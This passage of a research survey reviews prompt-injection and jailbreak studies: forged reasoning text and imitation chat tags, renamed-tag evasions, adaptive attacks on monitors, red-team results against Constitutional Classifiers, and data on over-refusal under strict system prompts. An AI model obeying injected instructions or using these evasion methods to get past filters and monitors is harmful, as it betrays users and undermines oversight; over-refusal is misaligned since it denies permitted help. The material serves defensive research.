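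Their agent test is more convincing because the harmful command never changed. They placed it in 212 different contexts, some of which stated in plain words who was speaking, while others imitated chat formats, and measured the userness of the command itself. Across 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% at the lowest levels of userness to 70% at the highest. Contexts that attributed the command to the user made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for userness. A plain statement, which anyone can write, had much the same effect inside the model as a real tag.

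Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the claimed role, because attributing a command to the user might make it more effective for reasons unrelated to userness. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01. By that estimate, a rise of ten percentage points in userness multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6).

### Perceiving a role or memorising an attack

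Suppose the retailer's assistant reads a product review that contains a command to send out the customer list. It could refuse because it recognises the review as tool output, which has no authority to give orders, or because the command resembles attacks it has seen in training. Ye and colleagues call the first role perception and the second attack memorisation.

An assistant that perceives roles and one that remembers known attacks would both pass a test made of familiar attacks, but only the first would hold up against new wording. If the assistant relies on memory, an attacker can keep rephrasing the command until it no longer resembles the training examples. Past-tense requests got through refusal training because of the same weakness. It also fits what Ye and colleagues point out, that people who adapt their attacks reach success rates near 100% on models with near-perfect benchmark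 scores.

They conclude that current models rely on memorisation. They have direct evidence that style overrides tags in the four open models they probed, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters. For larger closed models, the conclusion rests on behaviour. Their essay cites a May 2026 test in which automated attacks still succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4. Companies have released newer models since then.

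Memorisation can also make a model less useful. The essay suggests that closed models resist forged reasoning by learning to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own. A model that can't tell where such text came from has to apply the same test to its real trace. It may then ignore sound conclusions, and anyone who monitors the trace can no longer assume the model will act on it. Similarly, an agent that treats every upload as suspicious will sometimes refuse one its user asked for.

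### Whether the probes find a cause

The probes show that role confusion and obedience are correlated. Ye and colleagues base their claim that confusion causes obedience on changes to the text. For instance, removing the reasoning style lowered both CoTness and attack success. But style might affect the two separately, in which case the confusion would not cause the obedience. A stronger test would be to change the role signal inside the model without changing the text. In a forum discussion, one of the researchers agreed that the direction the probes find is a downstream measurement, not the cause, and said that some early attempts to steer models had been promising but had not proved robust.

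In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) ran such a test on two open models by pushing the activations of tool output along the axis between user and tool text. This changed the attack success rate on gpt-oss-20b, but a push of the same strength did not change it on Qwen3-30B. Userness also predicted which attacks would succeed on gpt-oss-20b, at all 12 layers examined, but not on Qwen3-30B. Ye and colleagues had found that style overrides tags in a version of that Qwen model too, so a model can apparently confuse roles internally without that confusion determining which instructions it follows.

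Even the gpt-oss-20b results don't fit the simplest version of the account, in which an injection must look like user text overall to succeed. Successful injections were more user-like than failed ones, but in 96% of samples the injected text registered as more tool-like than the legitimate record beside it.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied where in the network the signal starts to matter. They used the older and smaller Qwen-2.5-7B and a direction d that separates commands the user wants carried out from commands the user only wants summarised. They took pairs of prompts that called for different tools and exchanged only the part of the activation that lay along d:

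h′ = h + d (d · (h_D − h))

Here d has length 1, h is the activation being edited, and h_D is the activation from the other prompt. At layers 8 to 16, the exchange never changed which tool the model chose, although a probe could already read the role. At layers 18 to 22, the exchange changed the choice in 82% to 98% of 100 pairs. Exchanging everything except that part changed the choice in only 4% to 7% of pairs.

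This result is hard to interpret because both prompts in a pair were genuine user requests, one for the weather and one for a sum, so they differed in the tool they needed but not in role. If swapping the "role" part switches the tool, that part must also carry information about the model's next action by those layers. In a separate, more direct test, reducing the signal along this direction cut attack success from 46% to 26% without hurting ordinary tasks, though a smaller Qwen model showed no clear effect.

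Role signals also detect prompt injections only moderately well. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) trained role probes on two models and used them to detect injections by how strongly the untrusted text registered as system text. In this exploratory test, the probes scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Together, these studies support role confusion as a cause of successful injections on gpt-oss-20b, the model Ye and colleagues studied most closely, but they don't establish it as the general cause.

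### What happens when the tags are removed

If style overrides tags, adding reasoning tags around a forged thought should make little difference. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues tested this with two large open models in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026). They asked an agent to summarise a business document containing hidden text meant to make it either add a backdoor to shared code or open a connection through which an attacker could read secrets. They ran each combination 50 times, and people read every transcript.

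| Style of the hidden text | Target | Success with typed tags (secrets / backdoor) | Success without tags (secrets / backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | MiniMax-M2.5 | 42% / 50% | 8% / 10% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20% / 14% | 6% / 2% |
| GLM-5.2's reasoning | GLM-5.2 | 16% / 0% | 2% / 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5's reasoning | GLM-5.2 | 0% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| A user's instructions | Either | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

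The bottom row supports Ye and colleagues, since the same goals never succeeded when written as a user's instructions. However, the comparison tests more than style. As Illendula and colleagues acknowledge, the reasoning-style text also supplied a plan, because it came from traces in which a model had worked out how to do the task.

Typed tags made the attack on MiniMax-M2.5 about five times as successful, which is harder to reconcile with the claim that models ignore them. This may be because some software converted the typed tags into the model's genuine control tokens. According to Ye and colleagues' essay, commercial services normally break up a typed tag so that the model receives ordinary characters.

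The effect also varied between models. In a simpler test, the researchers tried to get three other models to reveal customer records from their system prompts. Without the tags, the success rate fell from 13.4% to 3.8% on GLM-5.3-Flash and from 13.5% to 9.8% on Qwen3.8-27B. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next it rose from 10.6% to 11.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Tag removal is worth doing, even though Illendula and colleagues call it an unreliable defence. It takes little effort and stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded against MiniMax-M2.5 with tags present. It may also make attacks easier to notice. In one set of runs on GLM-5.2, the agent's final reply failed to mention the hidden text 92% of the time with tags, but only 22% of the time without them.

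They also warn that removing tags can move leaks from the answer into the reasoning trace, where a user won't see them. Their figures support this for Qwen3.8-27B but not for GLM-5.3-Flash. Leaks found only in the trace rose from about 18 to 33 per 1,000 runs on Qwen and fell from about 19 to 11 on GLM, although they made up a larger share of GLM's remaining leaks.

### How much an injection asks for

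A broader but weaker test covered 42 models in more than 4,000 trials, with only six trials per model in each condition. It was written up for the forum LessWrong, whose automatic screening rejected the post under a rule against AI-assisted writing. Its main finding was that models followed a small demand more often than a large one. Text in a tool result that told the model to add a word to its answer succeeded in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%). Equally calm text that told the model to drop the user's question and reply only with that word succeeded in 33 of 96 (34.4%). An angrier version of the second demand succeeded about as often, at 38.5%.

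The scoring exaggerates the gap because a trial counted as a success if the word appeared and the model didn't flag it, which is nearly the same as following the easier instruction. The result is still plausible, since a model can add a word without failing its user. It also matters in practice, because real attackers usually want something extra done while the task continues normally.

Wording mattered more when the demand stayed the same. In another part of the test, a support ticket contained a request for the model to issue an unjustified refund. A calm note worked in 24 of 48 trials, an open instruction to ignore its refund policy worked in 9, and a polite aside worked in 1.

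Claude Opus 5 ignored an instruction in a tool result in all six trials, but obeyed the same words in all six trials when they came in a user message. At least in this small test, it was using the real boundary between roles. But imitation boundaries typed into the tool result led it to obey the instruction in 33% or 83% of trials, depending on the format.

The other model, Qwen3.5, identified the injection in its reasoning trace in 62 of 86 trials but complied in 39, so it must have done both in at least 15. In some traces, it reasoned that the tester wanted it to comply. When it did both, it already recognized where the text came from, so better role perception would not have helped unless the model also gave the source proper weight.

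### Marking the role of every token

A role tag appears only at the edges of a passage, and the model has to carry its meaning across everything in between. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, proposed attaching the role to each token instead. A model begins by turning every token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Their method adds a second list for the role:

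input for token i = embedding of the token + embedding of its role

The default roles are system, user, data and output. The model learns the role embeddings along with its other weights during instruction training. The software assigns the roles, so an attacker who controls only the text can imitate a user's style but can't change the role embedding.

The role signal could still fade as the text passes through the network. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) therefore adds it again at intermediate layers. The signal has three privilege levels, with system and user instructions together at the top. It can help an agent give less weight to instructions in a web page, but it can't mark the retailer's rules as ranking above a customer's request.

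Role embeddings have other limits. Only someone who can train the model can add them. If a user pastes a web page containing malicious instructions into a message, the software will label it as user text. The embedding also only supplies information about the role, and the model still has to learn to use it when the style of a text suggests a different role. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to check whether a defence changes how a model represents roles or just teaches it to recognise more attack patterns.

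Russinovich's method, CounterSteer, works without retraining the model. For each model, he finds a direction in the activations that separates injections the model followed from those it resisted, then subtracts that direction from every token of tool output. The method needs no detector because it treats all tool output the same way. On five open models, attack success on unseen examples fell from 21–100% to 0–17%, and the models kept 93–100% of their performance on ordinary agent tasks. An attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 17.5% of the time on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 67% without the defence.

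The method requires access to the model's internals and doesn't cover text that users paste into their messages. It can also interfere with legitimate work on the retrieved text. When the researchers placed test questions inside tool output, gpt-oss-20b's score for following instructions fell by 15.2 percentage points. Directions may also need refitting for each source of text, since Yu and colleagues found that those fitted to one source worked poorly on others.

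CounterSteer is weakest when the agent calls the right tool but fills in a value the attacker supplied, such as the recipient of an email. An adaptive search for mild wording still succeeded on 13 of 18 such samples. The model tends to quote the injected sentence in its reasoning and then adopt it, so the instruction becomes part of the model's own reasoning before it decides. Neither subtracting a direction from the tool output nor steering the model while it wrote prevented this. For these attacks, Russinovich recommends adding software that tracks where each value came from and accepts it only if it traces back to the user or to a source the user named.

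## When system and user instructions conflict

A model that can identify who wrote each instruction must still choose which to follow when two conflict. Developers train models to choose using the instruction hierarchy, which ranks system, developer, user and tool instructions. If a retailer limits its assistant to orders and refunds and a customer asks for a sonnet, the assistant should follow the retailer's instruction.

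### How the hierarchy settles a conflict

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed OpenAI's first version of the hierarchy. It ranked only system, user and tool messages, and OpenAI later added a level for developers between system and user. Wallace and colleagues argued that jailbreaks and prompt injections succeed largely because models often give a system prompt no more priority than text from users and strangers. They wanted models to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit with the higher ones and ignore those that conflict with them. Willison pointed out, in a blog post also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy*, that some lower-ranking requests are harmless and that refusing them can make the product worse.

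Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the ranking from system to developer, user and tool, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if the two sets share at least one response

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

and the model should choose its response from the last set.

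Suppose the system prompt requires English and the customer asks for a short answer in French. No answer satisfies both, so the procedure, read literally, drops all of the customer's instructions, including the request for brevity. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensible version, in which the model rejects only the conflicting part and still helps with the rest.

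The procedure also shows why a renamed reasoning tag gets past a ban on the usual name. The ban allows any response that uses a different tag, so the customer's request doesn't conflict with it and the procedure accepts both instructions.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI calls its version of the hierarchy the chain of command and publishes it in the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every policy in the document and every instruction has an authority level. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, so no user or developer can authorize help with making a bomb. Most other policies are defaults, so a user who asks the model to roast them can override the default against abuse, even though OpenAI wrote it.

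When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow the "letter and spirit" of the higher one. A ban on one tag name, for example, may be a badly worded attempt to hide all reasoning, in which case renaming the tag would violate its spirit. The current version of the Spec, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced on October 29, 2026, puts more weight on the spirit of instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the chain of command now comes under faithfulness to human intent, one of the five values that organize the company's guidance. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, explains that a model should now work out the purpose of an instruction before applying it. If a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants, for example,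 it should leave out the pregnancy the user mentioned in another conversation.

A model that interprets instructions by their purpose may also guess wrongly and enforce a restriction the operator never intended. The Spec may not help much with such cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes the company's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

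### Noticing, ranking and acting

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, divide obedience into steps, any of which can fail:

1. Noticing: the model finds the instructions that matter for its reply and sees that they conflict.
2. Ranking: it works out which instruction has priority.
3. Acting: it writes a reply that follows the instruction with priority.

Their formal definitions count an overlooked conflict as a ranking error, but their scoring rule counts it as a failure to notice.

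A conflict can be hard to notice because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and only information in another. In one example, an email asks when a company's next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the assistant can just report the question. But if the user wants the assistant to answer the emails, the question becomes a request to reveal the release date, which conflicts with a system prompt that forbids sharing project details.

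A renamed tag can defeat an assistant at this step because, if the ban doesn't mention the new name, the assistant sees no conflict between the instructions and so doesn't rank them.

To find out which step fails in practice, Kariyappa and Suh took conflicts between system and user instructions from IHEval, an existing benchmark. They put zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. At each length, they used 541 conflicts over things like capitalization or word count, and 1,860 over safety, such as keeping an access code secret. When a reply violated the system prompt, they used another model to find the first step that had gone wrong in the reasoning trace.

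Failures generally became more common as the conversation grew longer. On formatting conflicts, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at ranking when there were no exchanges in between, but increasingly failed at noticing in longer conversations. Gemma-4-31B also shifted towards failures of noticing, although it failed much less often. On safety conflicts, Qwen's errors were mainly in ranking, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly failed at acting, reaching the right decision in its trace but breaking the rule in its reply. In one such case, a model noted in its trace that it must not reveal an access code, then restated its instructions to the user, including the code.

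These labels are approximate, because a model may take account of an instruction without mentioning it in its trace.

A smaller test on Gemma gives clearer evidence about whether models detect these conflicts. The system prompt required English, and the user's last message asked for French. Gemma stayed in English 61.7% of the time with one exchange in between, and never with eight. But when the researchers asked it separately whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered correctly almost every time. Gemma could identify the conflict when asked, but it didn't reliably use that ability while answering the user.

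### IH-Benchmark

In July 2026, McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer published IH-Benchmark, a broader test with 2,323 scenarios in which instructions conflict and 365 controls in which they don't. They ran each scenario five times on 32 model configurations. In some scenarios the user's message conflicted with the system prompt, and in others text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's task. A reply to a conflict passed if it kept to the higher-ranking instruction.

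| What the higher-ranking instruction protected | System prompt against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | not tested |
| Arguments and targets of tool calls | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Format and language of the reply | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Confidential information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
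| The user's original task | not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models averaged 96.6% and 98.3% on the controls, so the failures came mostly from the conflicts. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. A model that followed the system prompt over conflicting user instructions did not necessarily follow the user's task over conflicting tool output. Grok 4.20 with reasoning did the first 92.7% of the time but the second only 61.2% of the time.

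Models scored lowest in the table on following format and language instructions when tool output conflicted with them. This fits the earlier finding that models follow small injected demands more readily than large ones. Changing the language of a reply does little damage compared with sending out someone's records. Models obeyed a total ban on tools less often (53.2%) than a ban on one particular tool (89.5%).

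McCauley and colleagues also compared direct challenges with indirect ones. If the system prompt banned the word "example", a direct request asked the model to say it, and an indirect one asked for a couple of examples. Average compliance with the system prompt was 85.8% for direct requests and 83.1% for indirect ones. Grok fell from 96.3% to 86.3%, but one Qwen model did better on the indirect requests. The benchmark probably understates how hard indirect framing is to resist, because the natural answer to its indirect requests still breaks the letter of the rule, while reasoning under a new tag name doesn't.

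Operators can improve compliance by changing the wording of their instructions. Telling the model to ignore attempts to override a rule, and extending the rule to encoded text, raised compliance with the rule from 78.3% to 93.2% when users made direct requests. A stricter version scored 85.0%, but it also required a scripted refusal, so some of its failures may be replies that followed the rule but left out the script. Warnings about tool output raised average compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok went from 31.0% to 88.9%, while Nova 2 Lite, which started at almost the same level, reached only 35.2%, so operators need to test a warning on the model they use. The companies behind the strongest models in the test have since released newer ones.

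### A model that sides with the user

In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (August 2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues examined the internals of a model that usually follows the user over the system prompt. They first tested eight open models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them.

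When the system and user instructions didn't conflict, all the models followed them at least 94% of the time on average. When they did, the share of replies that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

A model might favour a system prompt simply because it comes first. The researchers therefore put both instructions into the user's message as well and calculated

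system authority = (share following the system prompt in a conflict) − (share following the first instruction when both come from the user)

Gemma-4-31B scored +0.45, so it was responding to the system role and not only to the order of the instructions. Gemma-3-27B scored +0.02, perhaps because its message format has no system role and merges system text into the user's turn. Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.29, so putting an instruction in its system prompt made it less likely to follow that instruction.

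The researchers then read Llama's activations at the last token before its reply. A simple classifier used these to predict whether Llama would follow the system or the user instruction, and was right 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the researchers had phrased them reached 80%, so the activations carry further information about the outcome. This doesn't show that Llama recognised the system prompt's authority. As Balp-Straffon and colleagues acknowledge, any model that sometimes follows one side and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere.

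To see whether they could change the outcome, they steered the model with

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is a direction that points towards following the system prompt, and α sets the strength of the push. They made v by averaging four directions, each fitted to one type of conflict. At layer 12 with α = 7, the share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

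Counting only coherent replies was important because, with another direction, the automatic check counted 27.6% of replies as following the system prompt even though 98.3% of the output was repetition loops. The direction that best separated the two outcomes also steered poorly, reaching only 0.156, so how accurately a direction classifies outcomes doesn't reliably show whether it controls behaviour.

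The researchers tested the direction on one small, older model, using four conflicts over formatting, tense and greetings. They had used the same conflicts to build the direction, and it still had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements. It is unknown whether it would work on other conflicts, let alone on safety rules.

### Refusing more and judging better

An operator worried about harmful requests may add a line to the system prompt telling the model to be careful. If the model then refuses more harmful requests, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separated these effects in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026) using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals.

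Let H be the refusal rate on harmful requests and F the refusal rate on harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily. The method assumes that the model's internal evidence of harm follows two normal curves of equal width, one for each kind of request.

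Some invented figures show the difference:

| System prompt | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| With a stricter safety line | 0.90 | 0.20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| With a line that improves judgement | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.00 |

A test made only of harmful requests would score the last two prompts equally, even though the stricter line has only made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

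Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under eight types of system prompt, such as prompts that favoured answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each type was written at three levels of detail. The type of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in response bias (c) that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variation in sensitivity (d′). Every model refused more readily under prompts that favoured refusal than under prompts that favoured answering. More detailed prompts also increased refusals without reliably improving sensitivity. The choice of model had a far larger effect on both measures than the prompt did.

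The evidence is strongest for open models, which the researchers tested on 850 requests. They tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The scoring also gives credit only for refusals, so a model that spots the danger in a question and answers with a safe alternative gets none.

Hardened rules may likewise have improved scores in IH-Benchmark partly by making models more willing to refuse. The benchmark measures compliance only when instructions conflict, so its scores can't rule this out.

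### Training on conflicts

Training can change how a model responds to any system prompt. OpenAI's 2024 version of this training used GPT-3.5 Turbo and had other models judge the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*. Models used as judges make mistakes, which a model in training can learn to exploit. Later researchers have preferred conflicts where a short program can check the answers.

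Zheng and colleagues built 7,192 examples from an existing collection in which the system prompt sets a checkable rule, such as writing only in lowercase. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with that rule. The model in training reasons about how the two instructions relate before it answers, and reinforcement learning rewards answers that follow the system prompt.

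On IHEval's tests of conflicting instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 34.8% with ordinary reasoning, 46.5% with a one-sentence hint in the system prompt that system instructions take priority, and 63.5% after training. Its scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed. The larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from 71.1% to 91.0% with the hint, and training added only a further 1.5 points.

The training examples contained nothing about safety. To test whether the skill transferred, the researchers put rules against dangerous advice into the system prompt, so that a jailbreak became a conflict between user and system. Compared with the best untrained setup, the three smaller Qwen models improved by between 18.6 and 27.6 percentage points on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, and the largest by 5.7. All four also resisted prompt injection better. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model from Microsoft,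 improved on jailbreaks but became more vulnerable to injection. Zheng and colleagues say further experiments must separate better suppression of harmful answers from false refusals, which is the distinction between d′ and c.

OpenAI's IH-Challenge adds an attacking model to training. Each task has a simple high-ranking rule and a program that checks whether the model being trained follows it. The attacking model writes a lower-ranking message, tries it on the current version of that model, and revises it after seeing the result. The rules are easy to follow on their own, so that a failure reflects the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way.

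| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Tasks in which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour, given a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Resistance to injections in an internal test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance to injections in a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
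| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could refine their attempts and shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke. They succeeded less often against the trained model even though they made more attempts per task, about 52 compared with 33, which is good evidence that the training helped. The perfect score on the internal injection test is weaker evidence because its attacks were fixed in advance. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

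The losses in chat quality are modest, but a badly designed version of the training would cause larger losses. IH-Challenge includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that is not secret according to the system prompt, and penalises the model for refusing them. Guo and colleagues also trained a model without these tasks. It was slightly more robust, at 95.7%, but its score on tests for false refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1% and its helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

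Goal-goal conflicts are another source of checkable examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two instructions for processing a text and runs a program for each, producing a preferred and a rejected answer without needing a model to judge them.

These programs check whether a reply follows the literal wording of a rule. In one example from Guo and colleagues, the system prompt bans the word "pixel" and the user asks for its definition. A reply that explained what a pixel is without using the word would pass the check, but would disappoint an operator who wanted to avoid the subject. Training on such rules may therefore do little to close loopholes. But the fall in unsafe behaviour is a reason for some optimism, since a safety policy describes what to prevent and can't list every wording of a request.

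### Warnings at run time

Gemma can spot a conflict when asked, which suggests a fix that needs no training. Kariyappa and Suh tried three versions. The simplest adds a fixed reminder of the hierarchy after the conflicting message. The second, an input monitor, has the same model check the latest message for conflicts while it drafts a reply. If it finds one, the software discards the draft and starts again with a specific warning. The third, an output monitor, checks the finished draft against the higher-ranking instructions and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

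The output monitor cut failures on formatting conflicts in long conversations by 81% to 99% across Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and the fixed reminder cut them by less. Results were more mixed for safety conflicts. Many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures remained because the output monitor often accepted refusals that quoted the phrase the model was supposed to protect.

The monitors also slow responses. For requests without a conflict, the input monitor raised Gemma's median response time by 17%, from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds, and the output monitor raised it by 48%. False warnings were rare on Gemma and GPT-5.3, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the input monitor gave them for 12.2% of harmless formatting requests, and the output monitor for 20.8% of harmless requests in the safety set.

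The monitors helped less when the attacker could revise each attempt. The input monitor cut successful attacks by 56% on Gemma, 45% on GPT-5.3, and by less on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the fixed reminder made results worse. The output monitor missed many successful attacks because it judged the drafts acceptable. The input monitor flagged nearly all the attacks that succeeded despite it, but the model broke the rule even after being warned. Blocking every flagged request would have stopped most of these attacks, but it would also have blocked the requests flagged by mistake.

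## Filters that stand outside the model

The monitors that Kariyappa and Suh tested had a model check its own work, and the model sometimes broke the rule even after a warning. A filter outside the model can block a message or an answer without relying on the model to follow the rule. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production systems filter both the main model's input and its output, and each filter requires an extra pass through a second model.

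### What each filter reads

| Filter | What it reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | The characters of a message or answer | The same content in another spelling or wording |
| Input classifier | What goes into the model | Harm that appears only in the answer |
| Output classifier | The answer | An answer whose meaning depends on the question |
| Exchange classifier | The question and the answer together | Anything too hard for it to work out |
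| Activation probe | The main model's activations as it reads and writes | Harm that the activations don't show, or show in a form the probe never learned |

A keyword rule compares text with a list of forbidden strings. It takes little compute, behaves predictably, and suits secrets such as passwords, which are useless to a thief unless every character is right. It works less well for other content. *Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese technology site iThome, describes a test that hid an invented company policy in the context of a Gemma 4 model and asked the model for it 20 times. Nineteen replies revealed at least two of the policy's three facts. A search for an exact code from the policy caught only ten of those replies, because the other nine had a backslash before each underscore in the code. A better rule could ignore backslashes, but it still wouldn't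 catch a paraphrase.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested PromptGuard 2, a very small classifier with 86 million parameters, on three explicit jailbreak strings and 19 bundles of files used in attacks on agents. The classifier flagged all three strings and none of the bundles, with at least 99% confidence each time. The test cut off every bundle at 512 tokens, so the classifier may not have received the harmful part of some of them. Any filter with such a limit can miss harmful text that comes after the cutoff in a long document.

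When a filter flags a request, the software can block it or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the second approach. Classifiers check everything a Fable model reads, including requests, files and search results. Flagged requests about offensive hacking or sensitive biology usually go to an older Opus model, and the user sees a notice.

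Routing makes a false alarm less harmful because the user still gets an answer, so the developer can set the filter to flag more requests. Users may still object to false alarms, and Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 to reduce them. Routing only restricts access to abilities that the weaker model lacks. If both models can help with a harmful request, only the weaker model's own safeguards can stop the user.

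### Why persuading the model does not persuade the filter

A persona or a claim of permission works on a model that has learned to do what users ask, but a filter only scores text. If a user tells the assistant to play a character without rules, the assistant may do so, while the filter just has more text to score. An attacker who wears down the assistant over several turns doesn't weaken the filter in the same way, because the filter has no earlier concessions of its own to continue.

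The attacker has to get past both:

P(success) = P(filter passes the request) × P(model complies, given that the filter passed it)

Wording that makes the model more likely to comply may also make the request less likely to pass the filter. Developers train filters on known jailbreaks, so a long and familiar role-play prompt can make a request easier to detect.

A separate filter should therefore help most against framings that rely on competing objectives. It offers less protection against mismatched generalisation, because its own training has gaps too. Most filters are themselves language models, so an attacker can write text aimed at the filter instead of the assistant.

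### How Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters, one for inputs and one for outputs. The filters are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. These jailbreaks matter because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a beginner would need reliable help with most of them.

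They made the training data in four stages:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. The forbidden side includes obtaining restricted chemicals, and the permitted side includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A model trained to be helpful, but not to refuse, wrote requests that covered the whole list, together with harmful and harmless answers.
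3. Other software translated and paraphrased these texts and added known jailbreak techniques. A model also invented new attacks.
4. The researchers added ordinary harmless conversations and fine-tuned language models on the mixture.

The permitted side of the list matters because harmful and harmless questions often share a subject. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weights input classifier, applies the same idea to other subjects. Its rules describe both the harm to block and the legitimate uses to preserve, such as journalism and support for victims.

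The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. At each token t, it estimates p_t, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, from the tokens written so far. If p_t passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. Training minimises

loss = Σ_t BCE(y, p_t) + λ × (error in predicting the next token)

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from y. The term weighted by λ keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. Because the penalty applies at every token, the classifier learns to recognise where an answer is heading before the harmful part arrives.

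### The 2025 results

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

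None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, even the best tester got only six across all their reports. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had triggered.

In most of the successful reports, testers either reworded a question until it looked harmless or got very long answers, which matched items on the automated grader's checklist through volume. Well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful request undisguised did not succeed, although they work on unguarded models. This supports the idea that persuasion aimed at the model has little effect on the filter.

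However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so no company could have offered it to the public. Sharma and colleagues then built a filter against chemical-weapons requests that needed less computation, and tested it with automated attacks. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Running the filters required 23.7% more computation.

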